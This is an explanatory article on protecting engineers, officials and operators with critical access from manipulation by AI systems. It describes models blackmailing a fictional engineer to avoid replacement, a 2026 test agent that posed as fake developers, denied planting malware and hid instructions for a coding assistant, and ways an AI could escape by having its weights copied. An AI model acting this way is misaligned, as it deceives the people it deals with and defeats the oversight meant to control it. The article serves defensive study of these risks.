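# Protecting people with critical access from AI manipulation

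## The idea of guarding a few people instead of everyone

Targeted protection against AI manipulation is a proposed safeguard against AI systems that might use people to do what the systems cannot do themselves. It would concentrate protection on the few people who could do great damage if an AI talked them into something foolish, since most people could do only limited damage. Examples include an engineer who can copy a powerful AI model, a grid operator who can cut a region's power, and a reviewer who clears orders for synthetic DNA. Such people have critical access, the ability to carry out or approve an action that is hard to reverse and that others cannot easily block. They are high-leverage individuals because a single decision they make can cause, permit or prevent very large harm. Most of the tools for protecting them are old, as nuclear forces, counterintelligence services and large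 companies have long tried to stop outsiders from bribing, blackmailing or fooling people in sensitive posts. The newer possibility is that an AI does the persuading, perhaps one that the target works with every day.

### Why an AI might need a person

Developers shape a modern AI model's goals through training instead of writing them line by line, and training can go wrong. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) defines a misaligned system as one that acts autonomously in pursuit of a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. According to the paper, an unintended goal can survive training if nothing in the training selects against it, or if the model learns to hide it and so avoids correction. Whatever the goal is, human control gets in its way, because people can retrain the system or switch it off. A misaligned system therefore has a reason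 to escape their control, for example by copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server outside the company.

An AI system may need a person's help to carry out a harmful plan because it can't log in to the right machine, sign an order or act physically. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that when a company uses its own model internally, employees still make the final decisions, so the model could influence an employee instead of breaking the software. The employee might widen the system's permissions, pass it information or copy the weights for it. The same applies outside AI companies, wherever a harmful plan needs someone to approve it or operate a control panel. But an AI that finds a way through the software doesn't need to persuade anyone.

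### Ways of moving someone

Dassanayake and colleagues sort the ways an AI could sway an employee into three categories: changing the person's incentives, persuading them and deceiving them. Each category splits in two. The office examples below all use the same request, an AI system asking an engineer for access to a locked server.

| Family | Form | How it works | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
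| Incentives | Inducement | A reward makes it worthwhile to comply | The AI offers the engineer a share of the money it will earn with the extra access |
| Incentives | Coercion | A threat makes it costly to refuse | The AI threatens to send the engineer's private messages to their manager |
| Persuasion | Rational | Reasons and evidence support the request | The AI shows logs of a nightly job that fails for lack of access |
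| Persuasion | Non-rational | An appeal works on emotions, social ties or mental shortcuts | The AI brings up the late nights it has helped with and how let down the team will feel |
| Deception | Explicit | A false statement leads to a false belief | The AI writes that the security team has already agreed |
| Deception | Implicit | An omission leads to a false belief | The AI lists the job files on the server and leaves out the model weights |

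Manipulation is harder to classify, but for security purposes it means influencing someone by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or applying hidden pressure, so that they act as the manipulator wants. An AI that spends weeks making an engineer doubt their judgment about security, until they approve whatever it recommends, is manipulating them even if none of its messages contains a lie.

Dassanayake and colleagues apply the word "manipulation" to everything in the table, including honest argument and open bribery, which is unusual. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that writers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but disagree about whether it is influence that bypasses reason, trickery, or pressure. Manipulation isn't always secret, since nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. *Evaluating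 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which circumvents a person's capacity to reason, and counts deception as a special case of it.

The broad list is still the useful one for a defender, because every row of the table ends with an open server and no single countermeasure covers them all. An engineer who believes a lie is an unwitting insider, someone with authorized access who causes harm without knowing it. A quick call to the security team may be enough to stop them. An engineer who has taken a bribe knows what is going on and will not make that call. An engineer persuaded by an argument also knows what they are doing but thinks it is right, and nobody has paid or threatened them.

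### Diffuse and targeted defense

Diffuse defense against manipulative AI means making a whole population harder to mislead, through public education, warning labels and tools that anyone can use. For instance, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in the output of language models. Testing models before release also counts as diffuse defense, since a less manipulative model is safer for every user.

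The public does need help. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it, over at least five exchanges, with a Google model that had a covert goal, while a control group read information cards slanted toward one side. The model was able to change people's beliefs and their later behavior, including what they did with money. Two findings suggest problems for diffuse defense. Results differed between topics and between countries, so a warning that helps British patients may do little for Indian investors. More frequent use of manipulative tactics also did not consistently make the model more successful, which suggests that a tool for pointing out the tactics could leave much of the influence intact. However, the participants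 came from crowd-working platforms, so the experiments provide little evidence of how a security engineer would respond when access to a locked server was at stake.

A more basic difficulty is that diffuse defense suits harms that add up from person to person, and harm from critical access doesn't. If AI-written propaganda shifts votes, a program that halves the number of people it fools roughly halves the damage. But if 200 employees can each open the server and training makes half of them immune to manipulation, an attacker who needs only one still has 100 to try.

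If each of *n* people gives in to manipulation with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 in 500, a figure invented for illustration, that chance would be about 63 percent with 500 people and about 4 percent with 20. Reducing the number of people with access can therefore lower the risk as much as making each person much better at resisting. The assumption of independence makes the defender's position look better than it is, because an AI can use what it learned from one conversation in the next.

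Targeted defense protects the people an attacker must reach. It is attractive partly because it is affordable. An organization can give 20 people interviews, special equipment and a colleague who checks their decisions, which no state could afford to do for 20 million. The defender can also find these people, because critical access usually belongs to a post, and the posts appear in access lists, rosters and chains of approval. Choosing which posts to protect still takes more care than reading a list.

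Protecting only a few people is also easier legally. People in sensitive jobs have already accepted confidentiality rules, background checks and some monitoring as part of the job, and their employer can move them to other work when doubts arise. A government that imposed the same measures on all its citizens to protect them from persuasion would do them much more harm than the average chatbot does.

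Finally, failures of targeted defense can be easier to detect. An organization can check whether someone opened a server without proper authority, but it is very hard to tell whether a population has become more gullible. This advantage holds only for discrete acts. Dassanayake and colleagues also describe a slower attack, in which an AI system earns a research team's trust and gradually persuades its members that safety checks are holding up important work. Every step may then be properly authorized, and no single step should have set off an alarm.

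### The AI-box experiments

The idea of a lone gatekeeper goes back at least to 2002, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe in sealed hardware with one text channel to its programmer. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk the programmer into releasing it. His opponents said they could always just say no, so he proposed a game. He would play the AI, the sceptic would play the gatekeeper, and they would type to each other in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him.

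Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out. By agreement, neither side has published what they said. In an email that July, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would only say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing they were immune.

The two games show that a person can sincerely expect to hold firm, only have to refuse, and still give way to an ordinary human within an evening. It would be unwise to conclude much more from them. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers risked only a few dollars, and the world they were protecting was imaginary. Yudkowsky later played three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, won the first, lost the other two and stopped. Others have since played the game. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*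 reports two wins, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a gatekeeper's account. These reports come from volunteers who chose to write about games they found remarkable, so they are not a representative sample.

The protocol Yudkowsky wrote after the second game is more instructive than the score. The gatekeeper must keep talking, alone holds the power to release the AI, and may not consult real friends or insist that the AI convince a committee. A security officer would want to change all of these conditions by limiting contact, requiring a second person, and making it easy to ask for advice. Yudkowsky suggested versions with several gatekeepers but said he had no time to run them.

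The protocol also limits the attacker, who may not offer real bribes or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into releasing the AI by accident does not count. The attacker can still promise or threaten anything within the story, but the gatekeeper has nothing real to gain or lose. The protocol also leaves out everyone but the official gatekeeper. Yudkowsky remarks in passing that a real AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", and a plan to guard only the obvious people could fail in the same way.

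### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Twenty years later, an employee of a major AI company did take up the cause of a chatbot. In the fall of 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization, began talking to LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, to test it for discriminatory or hateful speech. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that the talk turned to religion, LaMDA brought up its rights and personhood, and Lemoine pressed further. In April 2022 he sent executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" Two senior figures examined his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as unethical conduct at Google, and published transcripts of the conversations with LaMDA. Google put him on leave in June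 and fired him in July. The company said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies, according to a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail (2022).

In Lemoine's own account, LaMDA played an active part. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that he insisted LaMDA had asked for an attorney and that he was "just the catalyst". But when Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that she had treated it like a robot, so it had assumed she wanted one. Once she phrased her questions as he advised, the conversation flowed. That looks like a program following its questioner's lead. It is weak evidence that LaMDA had any plan to manipulate Lemoine, and the case does not show a misaligned AI recruiting an insider.

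Lemoine's case does show that an AI system far weaker than today's can win over an insider. He had seven years at Google and a background in computer science, and his job was to examine the chatbot critically. An ordinary background check would not have flagged him as greedy or disgruntled. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, used to introduce him to newcomers as "Google's conscience". Dassanayake and colleagues warn of this kind of advocate, who acts in good faith because an AI has convinced them that it deserves moral consideration and that its restrictions are wrong. Google found out easily because Lemoine spoke openly, including to a mailing list of 200 people, but someone who kept quiet would have been much harder to notice.

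Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) reported Google's defense that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and nobody besides Lemoine had claimed that it seemed alive. This is Google's own count, and it includes only people who spoke up. Even if it is accurate, one in several hundred is too high a rate for a group in which any single member could release a dangerous system, though it would be good for a consumer product. As far as is known, Lemoine mainly gave away conversations, but the outcome could have been worse if he had also had access to something more dangerous.

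### Who would need protecting

Four groups of people may have this kind of critical access. Staff of AI laboratories can copy, alter or release powerful models. Public officials can authorize the use of force or lift a restriction. Infrastructure operators control power, water and communications. People who screen orders for dangerous materials, such as synthetic DNA, decide which orders go through. Each group is small compared with the general public, and many of the measures needed to protect its members already exist in some form. How much this protection would contain the threat depends on whether an AI needs one of these people to do very large harm. If it does, they form a defensible perimeter, a boundary small and clear enough to guard. If it can get the same result through a contractor, a crowd of ordinary users or a software flaw, much of the danger would remain even if all four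 groups were perfectly protected.

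## How an AI could win over a person with critical access

An attacker who wants to use someone with critical access has to identify them, learn about them, get in touch, gain their trust and finally get them to do or approve something. Spies and fraudsters have long worked this way. An AI system would go through the same stages, but could skip some if it already worked with the person every day.

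### The stages of an attack

An AI outside the organization has to start with public information, such as staff pages, professional profiles and records of who approved changes to software. It then needs a pretext for writing, because most people are wary of strangers who want something. An AI inside the organization avoids much of this difficulty. Dassanayake and colleagues expect AI companies to use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, with employees in many roles and at every level talking to the system. It may be able to read the lists of who has access. Employees wouldn't wonder why it was contacting them, and it may have done good work for months before it asks for something unusual.

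The AI would also learn about people through routine conversations. It is unclear how much this would help. Dassanayake and colleagues cite research suggesting that an AI can use personal information to persuade people more effectively, but Akbulut and colleagues found conflicting results in their literature review. In one study, messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while in another the tailoring made little difference. Blackmail is an exception because it requires personal information.

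The action the AI requests may look harmless. In Dassanayake and colleagues' example of a slow attack on a safety research team, the AI eventually persuades the researchers to let it examine its own weights, supposedly to find vulnerabilities. The researchers think they are making the system safer, and none of them decides to release the AI.

To carry out an attack like this, an AI must understand its own situation, including who has administrator rights and where its weights are stored. It must also plan over many steps, recover from setbacks, and have a good idea of what people believe and want. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues found existing models weak in all these respects and thought they probably could not sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world. But in July 2026, an AI agent spent about a day and a half trying to deceive real software developers.

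### Three claims about the threat

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned AI system inside an AI company would be likely to attempt manipulation, that the attempt would probably succeed within a few years if the company had no specific defenses, and that success could be catastrophic. They assume the system is already misaligned, so they do not estimate the overall probability of an attack. They think even modest probabilities deserve attention because the possible outcome is so bad.

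Dassanayake and colleagues argue that an AI would try to manipulate people with critical access, partly because a capable planner would notice what security researchers often say, that people are the weakest link in a secure system. They also cite some evidence from an experiment in which models trained to please users learned, without being asked, to manipulate the more vulnerable ones into giving good ratings while behaving properly toward everyone else. This is worrying because judging a model by how it treats a typical user could miss such manipulation.

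### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by casting it as an assistant at a fictional company and giving it emails to read. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs, the model tried to blackmail the engineer to prevent the replacement.

This figure comes from repeated runs of one contrived scenario, in which Anthropic deliberately left the model only two options, to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had more options, it tended to prefer milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

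Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent, so the behavior was not limited to one company's training. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in about 7 percent of those where it concluded it was being tested. A model that behaves well in a safety test may therefore behave worse in real use.

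These experiments are evidence only that the models were willing to make the threat. The engineer was fictional, so the experiments can't show how a real person would respond. Some people would give in and others would report it straight to the security team, and the choice may depend on whether they expect to lose their job for doing so. The models tested are also several generations old.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

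On the morning of July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving one of their systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They traced it to an AI agent taking a hacking test. Within about an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were being used to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of these runs, an agent acted on the live internet without permission, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organizations, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

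Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the Mythos 5 runs. These counts are a poor measure of how often the models tried to manipulate people, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and several of the others were purely technical. For instance, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, agents in several runs made attack tools on their own machines reachable from the public internet.

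According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the sustained effort began when the agent came across an internet domain in its test machine's records and then found a real developer whose email address used the same domain. The developer had nothing to do with the test, but the agent mistakenly concluded that it could reach its target by corrupting the developer's open-source software, including a network scanner called myNetwork. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but a maintainer has to approve it.

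The agent researched the software's maintainers and proposed an apparently ordinary bug fix containing hidden code that would install malware. It emailed two developers under invented names. It also planted hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant, in case it was easier to fool than the person.

A stranger spotted the malware and posted a public warning. Carrier Management (2026), which republished a Reuters investigation, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for projects to improve his résumé. The agent denied the accusation, then changed the code and said the suspicious part had been left in by accident. It also created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to vouch for the change and urge the maintainer to accept it. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's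 technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting as Brandt so that her opinion would seem independent.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where Demir ran its code.

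In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. Reuters gives more of the credit to Demir, who had no authority over the project and was not on anyone's list of people to protect. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have approved the change without Demir's warning. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

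A less dramatic run may matter more for defense. An agent publicly posted the details of its GitHub account, with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. If AI agents can pass on false identities and what they have learned, an organization that fends off one attempt may face a better-prepared one next time.

### How much the incident proves

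AISI gave several caveats. It had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The public does not get the models in this form. In a number of runs, AISI had also mistakenly given agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one, which led them to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task. And it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

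Willison considers it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. That is a fair view of the hacking, but open internet access explains only how the agent could reach a maintainer, not why it invented a German engineer to deceive that person. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behavior either, since AISI saw agents act this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The conditions may also be less unusual than they sound, because an AI company's staff may work with models that have fewer filters than the public version. AISI warns specifically about agents in internal research settings.

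It is less clear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews quotes it reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulations for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

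These findings weaken the excuse that the agent thought it was playing a game. A model that can reason its way to the false conclusion that its victims are imaginary is not much safer than one that recognizes they are real. It is unclear what would fix the problem. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested, in which case the better behavior might disappear outside the laboratory.

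The incident supports a somewhat different claim from the one Dassanayake and colleagues make. They describe an AI that pursues its own goal and wants to escape control. The Mythos 5 agent, by AISI's account, was trying to finish its assigned task. It turned to deception because a person was blocking what it took to be the solution. Any persistent agent with a hard task might do the same, so attempts are more likely than the original argument implies. They are probably also easier to notice, because an agent with no long-term plan has less reason to be patient.

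### Experiments on AI persuasion

To judge whether an attempt would succeed, Dassanayake and colleagues relied on experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. In one, GPT-4 received a few demographic facts about the people it debated and outperformed human debaters 64 percent of the time. In another, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect persisted for two months. A third experiment, by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), is closer to an attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders tried to sway people who were taking a quiz. The model did better than the humans even at talking people into wrong answers, although the quiz-takers earned money for right ones.

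The best comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or a leading AI model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

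The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table gives the corresponding shift for each group of humans and the AI's lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
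| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable to the others. All the humans except the random crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and researched them in advance. The coached debaters had also spent about eight hours practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

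The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which partners had told them falsehoods, which gives organizations reason to doubt that employees will notice when a system misleads them. The results also suggest that a slower and terser assistant would be less dangerous.

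Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily get them to act. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percent of the bonus, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 percent. The gap of 14.7 percentage points is large, but participants were giving up at most £1, and for a good cause.

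The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. But fading offers little protection if an engineer has already done something irreversible, such as copying a model's weights. A waiting period before sensitive actions might give people time to have doubts, but the follow-ups came too late to show whether a day or a week would be enough.

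Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, which looked specifically at manipulation, had more mixed results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its responses about public policy when told to use them, and still did so in 8.8 percent when given only a covert goal and told not to deceive anyone. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behavior, perhaps because participants recognized them or because the model used them when it was already failing to persuade.

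The results on behavior are mixed too, and they show that changing people's beliefs does not always change their actions, even when acting takes little effort or money. Compared with the information cards, conversations with the model changed what people did with their money only in the finance experiments, where they could stake a small bonus on an investment strategy. In the policy experiments, the conversations affected whether people signed a petition but not whether they donated. In the health experiments, they changed some people's preferences between two supplements without measurably changing what those people did.

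### Trained people and forbidden acts

None of these experiments asked a trained person to take a personal risk by doing something their employer had forbidden. Hackenburg and colleagues paid volunteers to have such conversations. The volunteers broke no rule by changing their minds, and had no security team to call. An engineer who copies model weights to an outside server knowingly risks dismissal and prosecution. A shift of 13 points on an opinion scale can't be reliably converted into the share of engineers who would do this.

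Knowing more about an issue may help people resist AI persuasion a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But these figures compare the AI with humans, so they don't directly measure informed people's resistance to the AI, and the knowledge involved was of a policy debate.

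The experiments may also underestimate the danger. Their conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and the persuaders were strangers. An AI system at work could have months, a good reputation and something to offer. It could also choose to approach people who are easier to persuade than the average employee. Over months of conversation, Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and an experiment with such short chats would be unlikely to find anyone like him.

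The closest tests to this situation are probably the evaluations by Phuong and colleagues (2024), cited by Dassanayake and colleagues, in which models tried to get participants to click a suspicious link or run code. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues knew of no test in which a model used manipulation to disable oversight or steal its own weights. The AISI incident was later an unplanned trial against real developers, and the attempt failed. One failure is compatible with almost any success rate, including a worryingly high one.

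Better experiments would help, but they could not show conclusively how likely an AI is to succeed. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a safe result, 99 percent confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts at each manipulation task. Even if every attempt failed, testers would need about 4,600 attempts per task, because a model that succeeds 1 time in 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of failing that many times in a row. Few companies have that many employees with critical access, and testers can't repeat the test on the same people as if they were new to it.

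The required rate for real use could be far lower. The paper's example of an acceptable risk is a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model gets its own weights out. Suppose that 200 employees each have one conversation with a model every working day, or about 50,000 conversations a year, and that the model is misaligned and tries to win over the employee in every one. Each attempt's chance of success would then have to be less than about 1 in 50 billion. No experiment on people could demonstrate a rate that low, so a company that wanted this level of safety would have to make sure that persuading one employee was not enough to get the weights out.

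The claim that AI manipulation would probably succeed is unproven for people with critical access. It is still prudent to assume it would, because the history of fraud and espionage gives little reason to believe that intelligent people in responsible jobs are immune.

### Impersonation of senior US officials

Humans have already used AI to try to deceive people with critical access. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of their targets were current or former senior officials. The impostors tried to build rapport and then get into the targets' personal accounts, which they could use to contact other officials while posing as someone those officials knew.

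In June, someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that the Washington Post reported in July. The impostor left at least two of them voice messages on the messaging app Signal. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

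These cases are misuse and do not show that an AI has goals of its own. A person picked the targets and decided what to ask for, and the AI supplied the voice. Investigators therefore have a person to identify and perhaps arrest, which would not be true if a misaligned system were responsible. But a governor who hears a familiar voice can't tell whether a criminal, a foreign government or a machine chose the words, and has to check the caller's identity in every case.

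The impersonations also show that an attack may need little persuasion. The impostor only had to pass for someone whose requests a foreign minister would normally take seriously. The Mythos 5 agent had to establish its invented engineer from nothing, and a suspicious student was enough to undo that work. Impersonating a trusted superior would have given the agent a better start.

### From a persuaded employee to a catastrophe

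Dassanayake and colleagues describe two ways a successful attack could lead to disaster. In the first, an employee copies an AI system's weights to an outside server. The AI then makes further copies of itself, gathers money and computing power, and becomes able to pursue biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, the company gradually takes safety less seriously, until its safeguards are too weak to stop the AI from escaping. The AI might speed this up by exaggerating how close competitors are.

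The first path has several steps after the employee's mistake, and each could fail. A large model needs expensive hardware, whose owner may notice how it is being used. The company would also have a strong motive to search for the stolen copy. Whether the AI could evade them depends on its capabilities, which persuasion experiments don't measure. The slower path is even harder to assess. Companies under competitive pressure sometimes relax their safety rules without an AI's encouragement, so it would be difficult to prove afterward that an AI had been responsible.

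The claim that one approval can do enormous damage is better supported, because it does not depend on an AI escaping. The attack on myNetwork was a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software to reach the people who use it. Carrier Management's report cites two earlier ones by human hackers. NotPetya paralyzed institutions across Ukraine in 2017, and the SolarWinds campaign gave Russian spies wide access to US government networks in 2020.

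The damage from this kind of attack depends much more on where the software is installed than on how cleverly the attacker got it approved. A lapse by the maintainer of myNetwork could have exposed the users of one network scanner, but the same lapse by someone who approves updates for a power company's control systems could put a whole region at risk, even if the AI's message were no more persuasive than the one Demir saw through.

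## Deciding whose access matters enough to protect

An organization that wants to protect people with critical access must first identify them, and job titles are a poor guide. A junior engineer on the night shift may be able to restart every server when a vice president cannot log in to any of them. It is safer to start with the harms the organization wants to prevent, then identify who has the access to cause them.

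### From harmful actions to names

The organization begins by listing actions that could do severe damage and that nobody could quickly undo. The list includes copying a model's weights to an outside server, because the company can't get the copy back, but not taking a website offline for an afternoon.

For each action, the organization then has to find everyone who can perform it, approve it or waive a rule that would otherwise stop it. People who can waive rules are easy to miss because they seldom use that power, and it may not appear in any computer's list of permissions. The positions in this table are examples, and a real organization would have to identify its own.

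| Harmful action | Who can perform it | Who can approve it | Who can waive a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's weights out of the company | Engineers who maintain the storage | The manager who grants access to it | The security officer who allows exceptions to limits on outgoing data |
| Licensing the release of a dangerous model's weights | The official who issues the license | The head of the agency | The minister who can grant an exemption |
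| Cutting a region's power | Control-room operators | The shift supervisor | The manager who can declare an emergency and let people in unchecked |
| Shipping dangerous synthetic DNA | Staff who release orders to production | The expert who reviews flagged orders | The manager who can excuse a trusted customer from review |

Nuclear forces sort their posts on a similar principle, by what each post allows its holder to do.

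Before it pays for any protection, the organization should remove access that nobody needs. In an invented example, 200 employees of an AI company have access to the server that holds its weights. According to the logs, 120 of them haven't used it for three months. Another 40 only need to run the model, which they can do through an interface that never exposes the files, and 15 worked on projects that have ended. Removing access for these 175 leaves 25 people. The company should also count five administrators who can give anyone access and two managers who can waive the rules, none of whom were among the 200, so it has 32 people to protect instead of 207.

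At the earlier rate of 1 in 500 per person, the chance that at least one gives in to manipulation falls from about 34 percent to about 6 percent. To get the same result through training alone, the company would have to make all 207 people more than six times harder to manipulate.

The calculation assumes that each person is no easier to persuade when the group is smaller. A human spy with limited time would give each of 32 people more attention than each of 207, so the risk per person would rise. An AI that can hold many conversations at once gains less from a smaller group. Cutting access also has a practical limit. If only two people can repair a failed server, one of them will eventually lend a colleague a password to cover the hours when both are asleep, and more people will have access than the official list shows.

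### Laboratory staff and their executives

At an AI laboratory, the engineers who can access the model's weights are the obvious people to protect. They include those who run the backups and those who install the model on rented machines.

People who can change a model's training are less obvious candidates for protection. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer et al., 2026) sorts the ways a model might pursue its own objectives into seven categories. In one of these, manipulation of successor systems, a model tries to shape the models that come after it. It might recommend training decisions that preserve its own characteristics, or argue against safety changes that would alter them. An engineer who took such advice could do lasting harm without copying anything, and might never find out.

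Far more people influence training than can copy weights, because any researcher who contributes data has some effect. Protecting all of them would mean protecting most of a laboratory's staff. A more practical rule would protect only those whose changes can enter a major training run without someone else's review. The laboratory can then shrink this group by requiring review of more changes.

The people who approve a model's release belong in the protected group, even though they may have no special computer access. Kumarage and colleagues explain why in describing leadership manipulation, in which a model picks out important decision-makers and tailors what it tells them so that they weaken safety measures, speed up a release or give the model wider permissions. They identify executives, regulators and safety leads who rely on AI for analysis as vulnerable. In their example, a model quietly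 discredits safety objections when it talks to executives, while appearing compliant to the safety engineers.

An executive persuaded in this way doesn't need to break a rule, because deciding on the release is part of the job, and the security team would see a properly authorized decision. A safety lead matters because they can object, and an AI that talks them out of objecting removes an obstacle without anyone having to act. It makes sense to protect the two together, because they may only discover that a model has told them different things by comparing notes.

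There is little evidence on how often models do this. Kumarage and colleagues gave 11 openly available models more than 1,000 invented scenarios covering the whole taxonomy, and used another AI model to judge the answers. The judge found risky behavior in 14 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model. But these rates combine all seven categories, and each scenario was a single exchange, so the study couldn't test whether a model would win an executive's trust over several months. The better argument for including executives is that one bad approval could do so much damage.

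### Officials and the people who brief them

Many official decisions can be reversed. An agency can often quickly withdraw a license it granted by mistake, so an official who grants licenses belongs in the protected group only if a license allows something permanent, such as publishing a model's weights. Officials who can order the use of force clearly belong in the group.

Officials who can suspend a dangerous activity are a harder case, because the harm comes from their failure to act. An AI might only need to keep such an official asking for one more analysis until it was too late, without ever convincing them that the activity was safe. An investigator would then find no forbidden act in the records.

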